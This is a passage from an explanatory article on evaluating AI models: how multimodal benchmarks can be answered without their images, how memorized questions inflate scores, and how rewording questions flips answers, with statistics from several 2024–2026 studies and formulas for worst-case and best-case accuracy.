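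The MMMU-Pro result is the most striking because the classifier saw neither the image nor the question, but 51% may be too high. Chandak and colleagues pooled two versions of the benchmark, and they split a benchmark's questions at random when it has no training set. If the two versions share questions, some of the options in the test half would also have been in the training half.

### Training on the test set

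Brown and colleagues turned this kind of probe into a check designers can run before releasing a benchmark. They divide the test set into five parts, train a text-only model on the questions and answers in four, and score it on the fifth. They repeat this until they have scored the model on every part. They then subtract the model's score before training to measure how much it learned from patterns in the test set.

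On VSI-Bench, which asks about the layout of rooms in videos, the score rose from 24.7 to 42.7, a gain of 17.9 points before rounding. Some patterns are easy to see. The answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". On CV-Bench, where the gain was 13.1 points, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that mention them.

On MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, the score fell by 0.7 points when measured by the probability the model assigned to the correct option. When only the model's top choice counted, the score rose by 5.4 points, so the test set may contain a few weak patterns. OpenAI's GPT-4o still answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. Most of that success probably comes from its prior knowledge.

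In another experiment, Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a video model on 10,000 questions that used VSI-Bench's templates but came from other scenes. Its score on VSI-Bench rose by 20.4 points, from 36.7 to 57.1. Without the videos, its score rose by 18.8 points, from 25.9 to 44.7. On a leaderboard, the first gain would look like a large advance in spatial understanding, but nearly all of it was possible without seeing the videos.

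Screening questions with one model does not guarantee that other models need the image to answer them. In *CHIMERA*, Chi, Hou and colleagues (2025) built a set of questions about Wikipedia diagrams and discarded those that could be answered without the diagram. They then tested 15 open models on questions that ask only what a diagram shows, and some models still did about as well without seeing the diagram.

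### Medical questions without the images

Asadi and colleagues ran the largest recent test of this kind on leading models. They tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six benchmarks of questions about images or videos, three of them medical. Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average, with medical benchmarks at the upper end of the range. They also often described X-rays and scans that nobody had shown them.

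The percentage of accuracy a model keeps without images somewhat overstates the problem, because it includes lucky guesses. On one of the medical benchmarks, which consists of yes-or-no questions, tossing a coin would score about 50%. If a model scored 70% with images, the coin would keep 71% of that accuracy. Raw scores compared with chance are easier to interpret, and *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) provides them for slightly older models.

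Gu and colleagues tested GPT-5 on diagnostic questions from two medical journals, with and without the images. Removing the images lowered its score from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on questions from *JAMA*. Many of these questions include a written case history that may be enough for a diagnosis. The researchers therefore selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. GPT-5 got 66.3% of these right with the image and 37.7% without it, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

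The answer options seem to have helped GPT-5 answer without the images. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with ones from other questions, its score without images dropped to 20%. Its score with images rose to 90.9%, because the images made the new options easy to rule out. GPT-4o scored 3.4% without images on the 175 questions because it usually declined to answer, so a low score in a partial-input test can be a sign of good behaviour.

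A text-only model can even rank first on a medical imaging benchmark. Asadi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on the public questions from ReXVQA, a benchmark of questions about chest X-rays, without showing it the X-rays. On held-out questions, it outscored every leading multimodal model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Unlike the radiologists, it had trained on more than half a million questions in the benchmark's style. We can learn little about medicine from this result, but it shows that a model can rank high on ReXVQA without seeing an X-ray.

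*NeuroQA* (2026), a benchmark of brain scans, reports that always giving the most common answer for each type of question scores 49.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 47.5% with the scans and GPT-5.2 scored 46.3%. Two clinicians averaged 48.9% on a sample of 100 questions, so the questions may be very hard to answer from the scans. Either way, a model could gain points on this benchmark by learning its most common answers.

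### What does success without the image or question prove?

A model can answer correctly from partial input without using a superficial cue. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) gives the example of a question with the options Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model that sees only the options might choose the soda can because it is the only drink. It might instead work out that the question is probably about recycling and choose the soda can because it is recyclable. The second approach uses the knowledge the question was designed to test.

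BenchMarker, a tool for auditing multiple-choice benchmarks, is meant to distinguish shortcuts from cases where a model infers the question from the options. Three language models answer from the options alone and then guess what the question was. The tool flags a shortcut only if the answer is right and the guessed question differs from the real one. A judge model compares the two questions, and the best judge agreed with human annotators 82% of the time. One weakness is that a model may choose the odd one out and only afterwards generate a question to fit it.

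The distinction matters to users who ask questions without giving answer options. A model that inferred the recycling question has the relevant knowledge and could probably answer when asked directly, but a model that picked the only drink among the options might not.

Background knowledge can also be a shortcut in image benchmarks. A model can give a good answer to "How tall is the refrigerator?" by relying on the usual height of refrigerators. Brown and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the benchmark is supposed to test whether the model can measure what it sees. Relying on the usual height would be sensible for a household assistant, except when the refrigerator is unusually tall or short. Whether an answer counts as a shortcut therefore depends on the ability being tested.

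A model might not use a cue, even an obviously superficial one. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that a model given both the question and the options does not necessarily exploit patterns in the options. They trained their classifier specifically to find those patterns. Given only the options, it answered 23% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly before training and 41% afterwards.

Comparing a model's scores with and without images does not show how often it used the images. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly with images and 60% without. It may have used the image for every correct answer in the first run and guessed in the second because it had no images. It could also have ignored the image on three quarters of the questions it got right in the first run. Asadi and colleagues accept this limit and do not claim that models never use images.

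One attempt to correct for shortcuts deleted every question that any of three models could answer without the image. On a microscopy benchmark, this removed 77% of the questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. The new score doesn't measure how well GPT-5.1 reads images. The questions have five options, so if three models guessed independently, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions, and those would be deleted too. The deletion also removed every question GPT-5.1 had guessed correctly, so any remaining tendency to guess lowers its score.

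### Changing the evidence instead of removing it

A better test keeps the input complete and changes one thing at a time. The tester can change the evidence so that the correct answer changes, or change the suspected cue without changing the correct answer. Either change can create a conflict case, where the cue suggests one answer and the evidence supports another.

| Change to the input | Correct answer | Model that uses the image | Model that uses a cue in the text |
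|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the image | None | Declines, or guesses from the text | Same answer |
| Swap in an image with the same answer | Same | Same answer | Same answer |
| Swap in an image with a different answer | Changes | Answer changes | Same answer |
| Change the cue and keep the image | Same | Same answer | Answer may change |

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, applied the two swaps to eight open-weight systems. They asked each system whether a chest X-ray showed a particular condition, then asked the same question about another patient's X-ray. In one swap, only one of the two patients had the condition. In the other, both had it or neither did. For each swap, they counted how many of the system's correct answers changed. The difference between the two counts measures how much the answers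 depend on the condition rather than on any change of image.

Qwen3-VL-32B changed 48.4% of its correct answers in the first case and 25.7% in the second, a difference of 22.7 points, so it clearly used the images. Mistral Small 4 changed 15.0% and 13.6%, so its answers sometimes changed with the picture but depended little on whether the patient had the condition. LLaVA-Med-7B, a specialist medical model, never changed a correct answer because it answered yes to every question. Always answering yes scores 100% on a block of 452 questions where every patient had the condition.

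Qwen3-VL-32B kept 64.3% of its correct answers when it was given no image, which suggests that it relies heavily on the text. But when the X-ray was replaced with random noise or a photograph of a cat, it and two other systems that use images kept only 25% to 41% of their correct answers, and every answer they gave was "no". The test without images would therefore have been confusing on its own. These figures depend on what a model does when the X-ray is missing, which can differ from how it reads a real one.

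The swap is also ambiguous, because a model may keep its answer after ignoring the new X-ray or after misreading it. Qwen3-VL-32B kept about half of its correct answers when the condition changed, but it may have ignored fewer than half of the images. Two radiologists scored 86% and 82% on a balanced set of cases, and the systems scored between 50% and 73%, so misreading must account for some of the unchanged answers.

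Gu and colleagues tried a similar swap on 40 journal questions, replacing each image with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which they regard as evidence of brittle shortcuts. But a model that ignored the images would have repeated its old answers and scored close to zero, so GPT-5 must have followed the new image in about half of the questions. The researchers also acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read.

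Changing the cue can give a clearer result. Geirhos and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats seemed to tell the colours of a maze's walls apart. The rats were smelling the paint, and they could no longer do it when the experimenters controlled for smell. In *Solving Spatial Supersensing Without Spatial Supersensing*, Udandarao, Karthik and colleagues (2025) ran a comparable test on Cambrian-S, a video system that counts the distinct objects in a long recording.

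Cambrian-S divides a recording wherever the scene changes unexpectedly, counts the objects in each segment and combines the counts. This works if the camera never returns to a room, as in the benchmark. Udandarao and colleagues played each ten-minute video several times in a row, which removes no evidence and leaves the number of distinct objects unchanged. After five repeats, the system's score fell from 42% to 0%. The failure can be traced to the assumption that every segment shows a new place.

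### Memorized questions

A model that has seen the test questions in training can use each question itself as the cue, an extreme shortcut that works only for those questions. Balepur and colleagues found online copies of 47% of the TruthfulQA questions they checked, and models tended to score higher on those questions than on the rest. Memorization would not help with a new random sample of questions from the same source, but other shortcuts would still work because the new questions would share the old ones' cues. Mirzadeh and colleagues ran a similar check by putting new names and numbers into GSM8K problems. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original problems was at the high end of the scores on the variants, which could be a sign of memorization. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the comparison with 20 open-weight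 models and found a statistically significant change in only 8. They also found that the new problems contained larger numbers, so part of any drop could come from harder arithmetic.

### Taking the cues away

If the cues are in the options, the simplest remedy is to remove the options. Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching, in which the model writes its own answer and a second model checks whether that answer means the same as a reference answer. The second model does not have to solve the problem, so it can be small. On difficult mathematics problems, a matcher with 1.7 billion parameters had an agreement of 0.97 with a rule-based checker, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance. Multiple-choice scores for the same problems had an agreement of only 0.26 with the checker, mostly because the model chose correct options for problems it could not solve without them.

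Answer matching would expose the model from the first section that relied on cues, choosing long and carefully qualified options. It also changed the ranking of several real models. It works only for questions with one identifiable answer, so questions such as "Which of the following is true?" must be rewritten or dropped. It does not remove cues in the question or the image.

Designers can remove questions whose answers a model can guess from patterns in the benchmark. Brown and colleagues used filters based on these patterns to remove 54% of VSI-Bench. The fine-tuned video model's score then fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without the videos and from 57.1 to 48.7 with them. The gap between the two scores widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4. The remaining questions are a different mix from the original, so the researchers released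 them as a separate benchmark.

Developers can also change the training data. Ahmed and colleagues showed models each training question with its proper image, a blank image and two wrong ones, and trained them to decline unless the image was right. Before this training, the models gave unsupported answers to 45% to 88% of test questions with blank or wrong images. Afterwards, they did so for 3% to 18%. Most of the remaining failures involved wrong images of the right general kind, such as another patient's scan. The training also led one model to decline questions with the proper image, at rates from 3.5% to 25% across four training runs.

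## How much do answers change when a question is reworded?

Even with the cues removed from a benchmark, the wording-dependent model from the first section would still change its answers when someone rephrases a question. A model's answer to the same question can vary with the wording, the template around the question, and the run.

The wording is the text of the question. "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is France's capital?" are two wordings of one question. The template is whatever the tester puts around the question, such as an instruction to answer with one letter, the labels on the options, or the spacing. A run is one pass of a model over an input. Two runs on the same input can produce different answers because most systems pick each word partly at random. Testers can reduce this variation with deterministic decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable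 next word. Some variation remains because a busy server may do its arithmetic in a different order and round the results differently.

Early studies mostly varied the prompt template. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2024) found that trivial formatting changes could move accuracy by up to 76 points, according to *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) reworded the instructions and called for evaluating models on many prompts, because rewording can change both scores and rankings.

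### Counting lost and gained answers

Suppose a tester has n questions and writes k rewordings of each. Let sᵢⱼ be 1 if the model answers wording j of question i correctly and 0 if it doesn't, with j = 0 for the benchmark's own wording. Four kinds of accuracy follow:

original accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ₀

mean accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ (sᵢ₀ + sᵢ₁ + … + sᵢₖ) / (k + 1)

worst-case accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ min(sᵢ₀, sᵢ₁, …, sᵢₖ)

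best-case accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ max(sᵢ₀, sᵢ₁, …, sᵢₖ)

For each question, the minimum score is 1 only if the model answers every wording correctly, and the maximum is 1 if it answers at least one correctly. The original and mean accuracies therefore lie between the worst-case and best-case accuracies.

A flip is a change from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, when the wording changes. For a single rewording, the loss rate is the share of all questions that go from right to wrong, and the gain rate is the share that go from wrong to right. Then

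accuracy on the rewording = original accuracy − loss rate + gain rate

Accuracy reflects only the difference between the two rates, so losses and gains can cancel. In this example, a model answers 100 questions in two wordings:

| | Right on the rewording | Wrong on the rewording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the original | 58 | 12 | 70 |
| Wrong on the original | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

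When the questions are reworded, the model gets 12 wrong that it had answered correctly and 12 right that it had missed, so its accuracy is 70% on both wordings even though 24 answers flipped. It answers 58% of the questions correctly on both wordings, which is its worst-case accuracy, and 82% correctly on at least one, which is its best-case accuracy.

Studies use different denominators to calculate how often answers flip. Here, 12 of the model's 70 right answers became wrong when the questions were reworded, and 12 of its 30 wrong answers became right. Both rates are 12% when divided by all 100 questions. When divided by the number of answers that could have flipped in that direction, the rates are 17% for right answers becoming wrong and 40% for wrong answers becoming right.

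### Thirteen models on four benchmarks

Faghih and colleagues tested how ordinary paraphrases affect 13 models' answers to random subsets of four benchmarks. SimpleQA has short factual questions, TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions, and GSM8K and the harder MATH-500 test mathematics. The models were four from OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-Mini), two Llama models with 8 billion parameters, and seven Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion.

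GPT-4.1-Mini wrote the paraphrases. Each prompt asked for either a structural change, such as reordered clauses, or a tone, such as formal or casual. The researchers discarded paraphrases that shared 80% or more of their words with the original, and those that GPT-4.1-Mini judged to have changed the question. They also required the original and the paraphrase to imply each other, as estimated by a smaller model. This requirement catches paraphrases that add or drop a condition. On GSM8K, an average of 8.4 paraphrases per question passed these checks. Five annotators then reviewed about 1,250 pairs, and their judgments matched the filter's results on 92% to 98%, depending on the benchmark.

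All the models used deterministic decoding. On the two factual benchmarks, four language models graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and the researchers kept a grade only if at least three agreed.

Mean accuracy usually differed from original accuracy by 0 to 5 points, and never by more than 7.3. Individual answers changed much more often. The mismatch rate is the share of questions whose grade on the original wording differed from their most common grade across all wordings. Qwen-3 1.7B had a mismatch rate of 23.12% on TruthfulQA, but its accuracy was 16.9% whether calculated from the original grades or the most common ones.

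Those mismatches include changes between "incorrect" and "not attempted" as well as flips between right and wrong. The paper's other figures imply that the model lost 22 correct answers out of 385 questions and gained 22, so 11.4% of the questions flipped. In the remaining 45 mismatches, the model changed between answering wrongly and declining to answer. GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, lost 45 correct answers and gained 46 on 1,040 SimpleQA questions, so its accuracy rose by only 0.1 points.

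The gains also suggest that memorizing the benchmark's wording does not fully explain the models' success. If it did, rewording would mostly turn correct answers into wrong ones, and models would be unlikely to answer a paraphrase correctly after failing the original.

Worst-case and best-case accuracy show how many answers depended on the wording. These are the results for five of the models on TruthfulQA:

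| Model | Original accuracy | Mean accuracy | Worst case | Best case | Mismatch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 16.9% | 18.3% | 7.0% | 37.4% | 23.1% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 35.7% | 38.6% | 16.9% | 63.0% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 55.8% | 40.2% | 72.2% | 16.4% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 65.2% | 61.3% | 44.1% | 75.5% | 13.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 73.7% | 58.5% | 85.7% | 9.1% |

GPT-4.1 had the highest score, but when the questions it had answered correctly were reworded, it got almost a quarter of them wrong in at least one version. The worst-case figures for the mathematics benchmarks are less certain because the paper gives two values for each model, such as 70.0% and 87.2% for GPT-4.1 on GSM8K.

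The same pattern appears in a medical setting. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about microscope slides of tissue. Paraphrasing had no detectable effect on any system's accuracy, but it changed the answers to between 8% and 23% of the questions. Some of those answers may have changed from one wrong option to another.

Since one wording often fails to elicit an answer that a model can give, Faghih and colleagues also had seven models write paraphrases of each SimpleQA question before answering it. Six of them gave more correct answers, but most of those six also declined to answer less often and gave many more wrong answers. Qwen-3 8B's correct answers rose from 2.7% to 4.0%, while its wrong answers rose from 48.3% to 76.3%. GPT-4.1 is better evidence that paraphrasing helps, since its correct answers rose by 2.4 percentage points with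 almost no increase in wrong ones.

### Separating wording from chance

Some flips might have happened without any rewording, because deterministic decoding doesn't remove all variation between runs. A follow-up study, *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), measured how many. Four models answered about 400 questions in seven equivalent wordings, five times each, with random sampling switched on.

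When Qwen-3 8B answered the same TruthfulQA question twice, one answer was right and the other wrong 6.6% of the time if the wording stayed the same, and 17.2% of the time if it changed. Rewording caused more disagreement than repeated runs in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was a Llama model that got only about 1% of the SimpleQA questions right, so rewording could rarely turn a correct answer into a wrong one. With deterministic decoding, repeated runs differed in correctness 0.2% to 4.9% of the time, and answers to different wordings differed up to 16.4% of the time.

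When researchers used five wordings of a question instead of running one wording five times, the chance that all five answers were right fell by 0.5 to 11.3 percentage points, while the chance that at least one was right rose by 1.1 to 9.7 points. A tester who runs one wording five times will therefore tend to overestimate how consistent a model is for people who phrase things differently.

Chance may explain much of the effect for strong models on easy mathematics. A second deterministic run of GPT-4.1-Mini on GSM8K flipped 1.0% of its answers to the original wordings. Its mismatch rate in the first study was 2.7%, which fell to 1.4% when the researchers required GPT-5 to confirm that each paraphrase had the same meaning. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that wording doesn't have a large effect on that model's usual answer. The weakest model, Qwen-3 0.6B, had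 a mismatch rate of 17.7% before the stricter check and 18.8% after it, so neither random variation between runs nor bad paraphrases can account for most of its instability.

### Model size and reasoning

The first study tested six sizes of Qwen-3 with and without long reasoning before the answer. Larger models were generally more consistent. Without reasoning, the mismatch rate fell from 17.7% for the smallest model to 4.1% for the largest on GSM8K, and from 21.9% to 13.7% on TruthfulQA.

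Reasoning raised accuracy and lowered the mismatch rate on average across the four benchmarks. On SimpleQA, however, it raised the mismatch rate at four of the six model sizes, including the largest, where the rate rose from 15.0% to 20.5%. This may be because reasoning can help a model solve a mathematics problem but can't supply an obscure fact the model doesn't know.

The follow-up found a similar split. On GSM8K, reasoning raised average accuracy across the six sizes from 89.6% to 92.9%, and raised worst-case accuracy by more, from 70.5% to 78.3%. On MMLU, it lowered accuracy by 3.0 points and worst-case accuracy by 10.9. Qwen-3 8B, however, gained 6.2 points of accuracy on MMLU while its worst-case accuracy fell by 4.4, so a developer who looked only at the benchmark score would have seen an improvement.

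### Two models with the same average

Even models with the same mean accuracy over many wordings can differ greatly in how much rewording affects them. Suppose one model answers half of the questions correctly in every wording and the other half incorrectly in every wording. A second model answers every question correctly in half of its wordings. Both have a mean accuracy of 50%.

Let aᵢ be the share of wordings in which a model answers question i correctly. If users ask the question in k randomly chosen wordings, then

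chance that all k answers are right = average of aᵢᵏ

chance that at least one is right = average of 1 − (1 − aᵢ)ᵏ

When a question is asked in five wordings, the first model has a 50% chance of answering all five correctly and a 50% chance of answering at least one correctly. For the second model, those chances are 3% and 97%. The second model is more useful to a programmer who can test each answer and try again. The first is safer if nobody checks the answers, although its users still need to know which half of the questions it can handle.

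In the follow-up, Faghih and colleagues looked for such differences among more than twenty models on six benchmarks, including MMLU and a test of whether models call software tools correctly. On MMLU, the mean accuracies of Llama-3 8B and Llama-3.1 8B were within 0.1 points of each other. But Llama-3 8B's chance of answering all five wordings of a question correctly was 10.0 points higher, and its chance of answering at least one correctly was 9.3 points lower.

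The researchers also compared 164 pairs of models whose original accuracies were within 3 points. In 143 pairs, the gap in worst-case accuracy was larger than the gap in original accuracy. In 40 pairs, the model with the higher original accuracy had the lower worst-case accuracy, and 16 of these reversals were statistically significant. Across all models, the two measures still produced much the same ranking. Original accuracy was a poor guide mainly for close comparisons, which people often make when choosing between leading models.

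### BenchDrift's wider range of rewordings

In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) used many more kinds of rewording and found a much larger effect. Their tool, BenchDrift, rewrites a problem in four ways. It can change the language, for instance by making a request more polite. It can also swap the names of things, put the problem in a new setting such as a farm or an artist's studio, or reorganize the problem's structure.

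The language model Mistral Large wrote the rewordings. A second model discarded any that would lead a new reader to a different answer, and a third graded the answers. On average, about 20 rewordings per problem remained, and MMLU had more than the mathematics benchmarks. Eight open-weight models with 7 to 34 billion parameters then answered 500 problems each from GSM8K, MMLU and MATH-Hard, once per wording and with deterministic decoding.

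Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 93.4% on GSM8K with the original wording. Across rewordings, its accuracy was 38.2% in the worst case and 99.2% in the best case. The average gap between worst case and best case was 74.7 points across all 24 combinations of model and benchmark.

Thakur and colleagues conclude that rewording helps weak models more than it hurts them, and that the reverse holds for strong models. Much of this difference arises because strong models start with more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to correct. Phi-4 originally got 467 GSM8K problems right and only 33 wrong. It lost 276 of the right answers (59%) on at least one rewording and corrected 29 of the wrong ones (88%). Mistral-7B originally got only 45 MATH-Hard problems right, and it lost all of them on at least one rewording. Its large net gain came from the 455 problems it had got wrong, so the gain is not evidence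 that weaker models are more robust.

Some rewordings did far more damage than others. These are the shares of originally correct answers that five of them broke, over all models and benchmarks:

| Rewording | Correct answers broken |
|---|---|
| Split the problem into a series of smaller questions | 48.9% |
| Restate it in the form of a program | 41.2% |
| Tell it as a story | 27.9% |
| Restate it in symbols | 25.3% |
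| Add whitespace | 11.7% |

In one example, a problem gives the thicknesses of four books and asks for the total. Phi-4 still answered correctly when the request was more polite or the books stood in an artist's studio. When the rewording asked a string of smaller questions first, Phi-4 replied that there was not enough information. The models largely agreed on which rewordings were hardest, with an average rank correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models. Restating a problem as a program also corrected 21.6% of wrong answers, more than any other rewording, so it seems to change how models approach a problem rather than only make it harder.

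Rewordings that kept a problem at about its original length turned 19.6% of correct answers into wrong ones. That rose to 28.9% for rewordings that shortened the problem and 34.7% for those that more than doubled its length. Because shortening problems also did more damage than keeping their length, the results suggest that making problems longer and harder to read is not the only cause.

Models were less likely to fail on a reworded question when they were more confident in their original answer. Thakur and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability that the model gave to the words it produced. When this was below 0.85, 38.1% of correct answers became wrong after rewording, compared with 18.5% when it was 0.95 or higher. These figures must count each rewording separately, because about 77% of all originally correct answers failed on at least one. Even a confident answer may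 therefore still have a low chance of staying correct across 20 rewordings.

BenchDrift gives stronger evidence that rewording changes answers than of how often it does. When it used other models to write and check the rewordings and grade the answers, the average share of problems on which a model lost a correct answer fell from 45.9% to as little as 34.0%, though the ranking of models by fragility hardly changed. No person checked the rewordings or the grades. The models answered each wording only once, so some of the changes must be random variation between runs. One score on the original questions also looks odd, since Qwen-3 8B got 48.0% on GSM8K in BenchDrift but 93.2% in the study by Faghih and colleagues. For each of the other two models that both studies tested, the two scores were within 4 points of each other.

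The two studies' worst-case figures are also hard to compare, because worst-case accuracy can fall but not rise as testers add wordings. In BenchDrift, 67.2% of problems flipped on at least one rewording. One randomly chosen rewording would have exposed 30% of these problems, five would have exposed 74%, and ten 93%.

### Results on newer models

Neither main study includes the newest frontier models. The strongest model in the first is GPT-4.1, and BenchDrift covers only fairly small open-weight models. There is less evidence on more recent systems, and most of it reports changes in average accuracy.

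*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim et al., 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 on six multiple-choice benchmarks, each with three styles of paraphrase. The most harmful style lowered Claude's accuracy by an average of 0.38 points and GPT-5's by 5.66. Typos and spacing changes lowered accuracy more, by 6.49 points for Claude and 9.32 for GPT-5. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do better at its normal setting. Claude's small drop on paraphrased questions could mean that its answers were stable, or that many answers changed but the gains and losses mostly cancelled out.

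*Hallucination-R1* (2026) trained a model to write paraphrases that expose factual inconsistency in a small Qwen model. The same paraphrases also made GPT-5 fail some questions that it had answered correctly in the original wording. The paper counted only questions that the tested model had first answered correctly, so its results can't show how many wrong answers the paraphrases would have corrected.

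*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from the Princeton group behind the twelve reliability measures mentioned earlier, tested the newest models in these studies. Its 15 models include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They worked as agents, carrying out tasks in several steps with tools such as a web browser or a customer database. The researchers ran each task five times with identical instructions, and separately with five paraphrases of the instructions.

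Sensitivity to paraphrase varied substantially between models, and the latest ones generally did modestly better. The measure was accuracy on the paraphrases divided by accuracy on the original instructions, with a maximum of 1. The model in the 100-question example above would get a perfect score despite its 24 flips.

Agents also varied a good deal when the instructions stayed the same. Rabanser and colleagues define consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate over repeated runs. It is 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if half of them succeed. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores only 0.36. Consistency was low for all the models, including the newest. So if an agent fails and then succeeds on a reworded request, the user can't tell whether the new wording helped or a second attempt would have worked anyway. *Humanity's First Exam* doesn't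 separate these explanations either, because it tests consistency across repeated runs and close variants of a question together.

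## Is wording sensitivity a fault of the model or of the measurement?

When a model's answer is marked right for one wording of a question and wrong for another, the model isn't necessarily at fault. The scorer may have rejected a correct answer because of its form. The rewording may have changed what the question asks. The model may also give different answers when asked the question repeatedly in the same words.

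The strongest case that the measurement is at fault comes from *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025). Hua, Tang and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, and found that rigid scoring methods create much of the apparent sensitivity to wording.

### How a scorer can create sensitivity

On multiple-choice benchmarks, the rigid method was log-likelihood scoring. It compares the probabilities the model gives to each answer option as the next text and takes the most probable option as the model's choice, without using anything the model writes. But in one template, the reply has to begin with "I have chosen option", and others number the options instead of lettering them. If the model is about to write "I", the method is probably comparing options that the model has no tendency to write next.

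The alternative was to let the model write its answer and have Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether it matched a reference answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across the templates fell from 0.28 with log-likelihood scoring to 0.005 with the judge. For the four open-weight models, the average correlation between rankings under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

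Free-text scorers can have the same fault. On NarrativeQA, which asks about stories, the rigid scorer counts the words an answer shares with the reference, so "Fifty years" gets only half marks if the reference is "50 years". Scorers can avoid this without using a language model. On MATH, a program that simplified expressions before comparing them gave rankings as stable as the language-model judge's.

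Using the judge also reduced the variation in two older models that Hua and colleagues tested. Llama-2's standard deviation fell from 14.1 points to 1.8, so the reduction doesn't depend on newer models being more robust. Earlier studies of prompt templates typically used rigid scorers, and some of the large accuracy swings they reported were probably scoring errors.

### Stable averages and unstable answers

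To check the judge, three students marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, under all 12 templates. They usually agreed with the judge. Their marks also show how often a question's result stayed the same throughout:

| Benchmark | Model | Same result under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma-2 | 52% |
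| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| All six | | 73% |

Hua and colleagues take these figures as further evidence that templates have little effect. But the same figures mean that the result changed at least once on 27% of the questions, and on 48% of those in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. A rigid scorer can't explain those changes, because people marked the answers. A question also counts as stable if the model always gets it wrong. That probably explains much of the 88% figure for SimpleQA, where GPT-4.1-Mini answered only 15.7% of the original questions correctly in the study by Faghih and colleagues.

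The stable averages and the unstable answers are compatible. Let aᵢ be the chance that the model answers question i correctly under a randomly chosen template. If the changes on different questions are independent, then

standard deviation of accuracy across templates = √( Σᵢ aᵢ(1 − aᵢ) ) / n

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the model's results on 14% of them are coin tosses, while the rest never change. The standard deviation of its accuracy is then √(140 × 0.25) / 1,000, or about 0.6 points. This is close to the 0.5 points found using the judge's marks for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, where 14% of the marked questions had unstable results. We should therefore expect a very small standard deviation even from a model with many unstable answers.

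The templates also leave the question unchanged. Most of the SimpleQA templates, for example, just add a sentence before it, such as one that begins "Channel your inner detective". A model that is stable under such changes may not be stable when someone rewords the question. The two main studies in the previous section did reword questions, and their scorers accepted equivalent forms of an answer, so rigid scoring probably doesn't explain most of the flips they found.

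### What worst-case accuracy measures

Even perfect scoring would leave a problem with worst-case accuracy, which can only fall as the tester adds wordings.

A model that has a 5% chance of failing on each wording of each question, independently of the others, has an expected mean accuracy of 95%. Its expected worst-case accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly in every wording, is 0.95ᵏ for k wordings. That is 77% for five wordings, 60% for ten and 36% for 20, although the model is the same and no wording is harder than another. A worst-case accuracy of 36% therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has a problem with particular wordings.

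But real failures are not independent. In BenchDrift, even rewordings that kept a problem's length made about a fifth of correct answers wrong. If failures were independent, only about 1% of correct answers would survive 20 rewordings at that rate, but about 23% survived. The number of rewordings per problem varied from 3 to 92, which may explain part of the difference. The rest of the difference suggests that some problems are much more fragile than others, and that worst-case accuracy does contain information about which ones.

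Testers can make worst-case figures comparable by calculating them for a fixed number of wordings. If a model answers c of a question's m wordings correctly, the chance that k wordings drawn at random are all among those c is

C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. A question that the model answers correctly in 18 of 20 wordings would count as a failure in ordinary worst-case accuracy. With five wordings, it would count as 0.55. Averaging this value over the questions gives a figure that other studies can compare with their own results for five wordings.

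A model's original accuracy also affects how fragile it looks, because a model that starts at 93% can gain at most 7 points but lose up to 93. Thakur and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98 between original accuracy and net loss. Net loss is the share of problems on which a model lost a correct answer minus the share on which it gained one.

Much of that correlation is arithmetic. Suppose that every model loses the same share L of its correct answers and corrects the same share G of its wrong ones. For a model with original accuracy a,

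net loss = aL − (1 − a)G = a(L + G) − G

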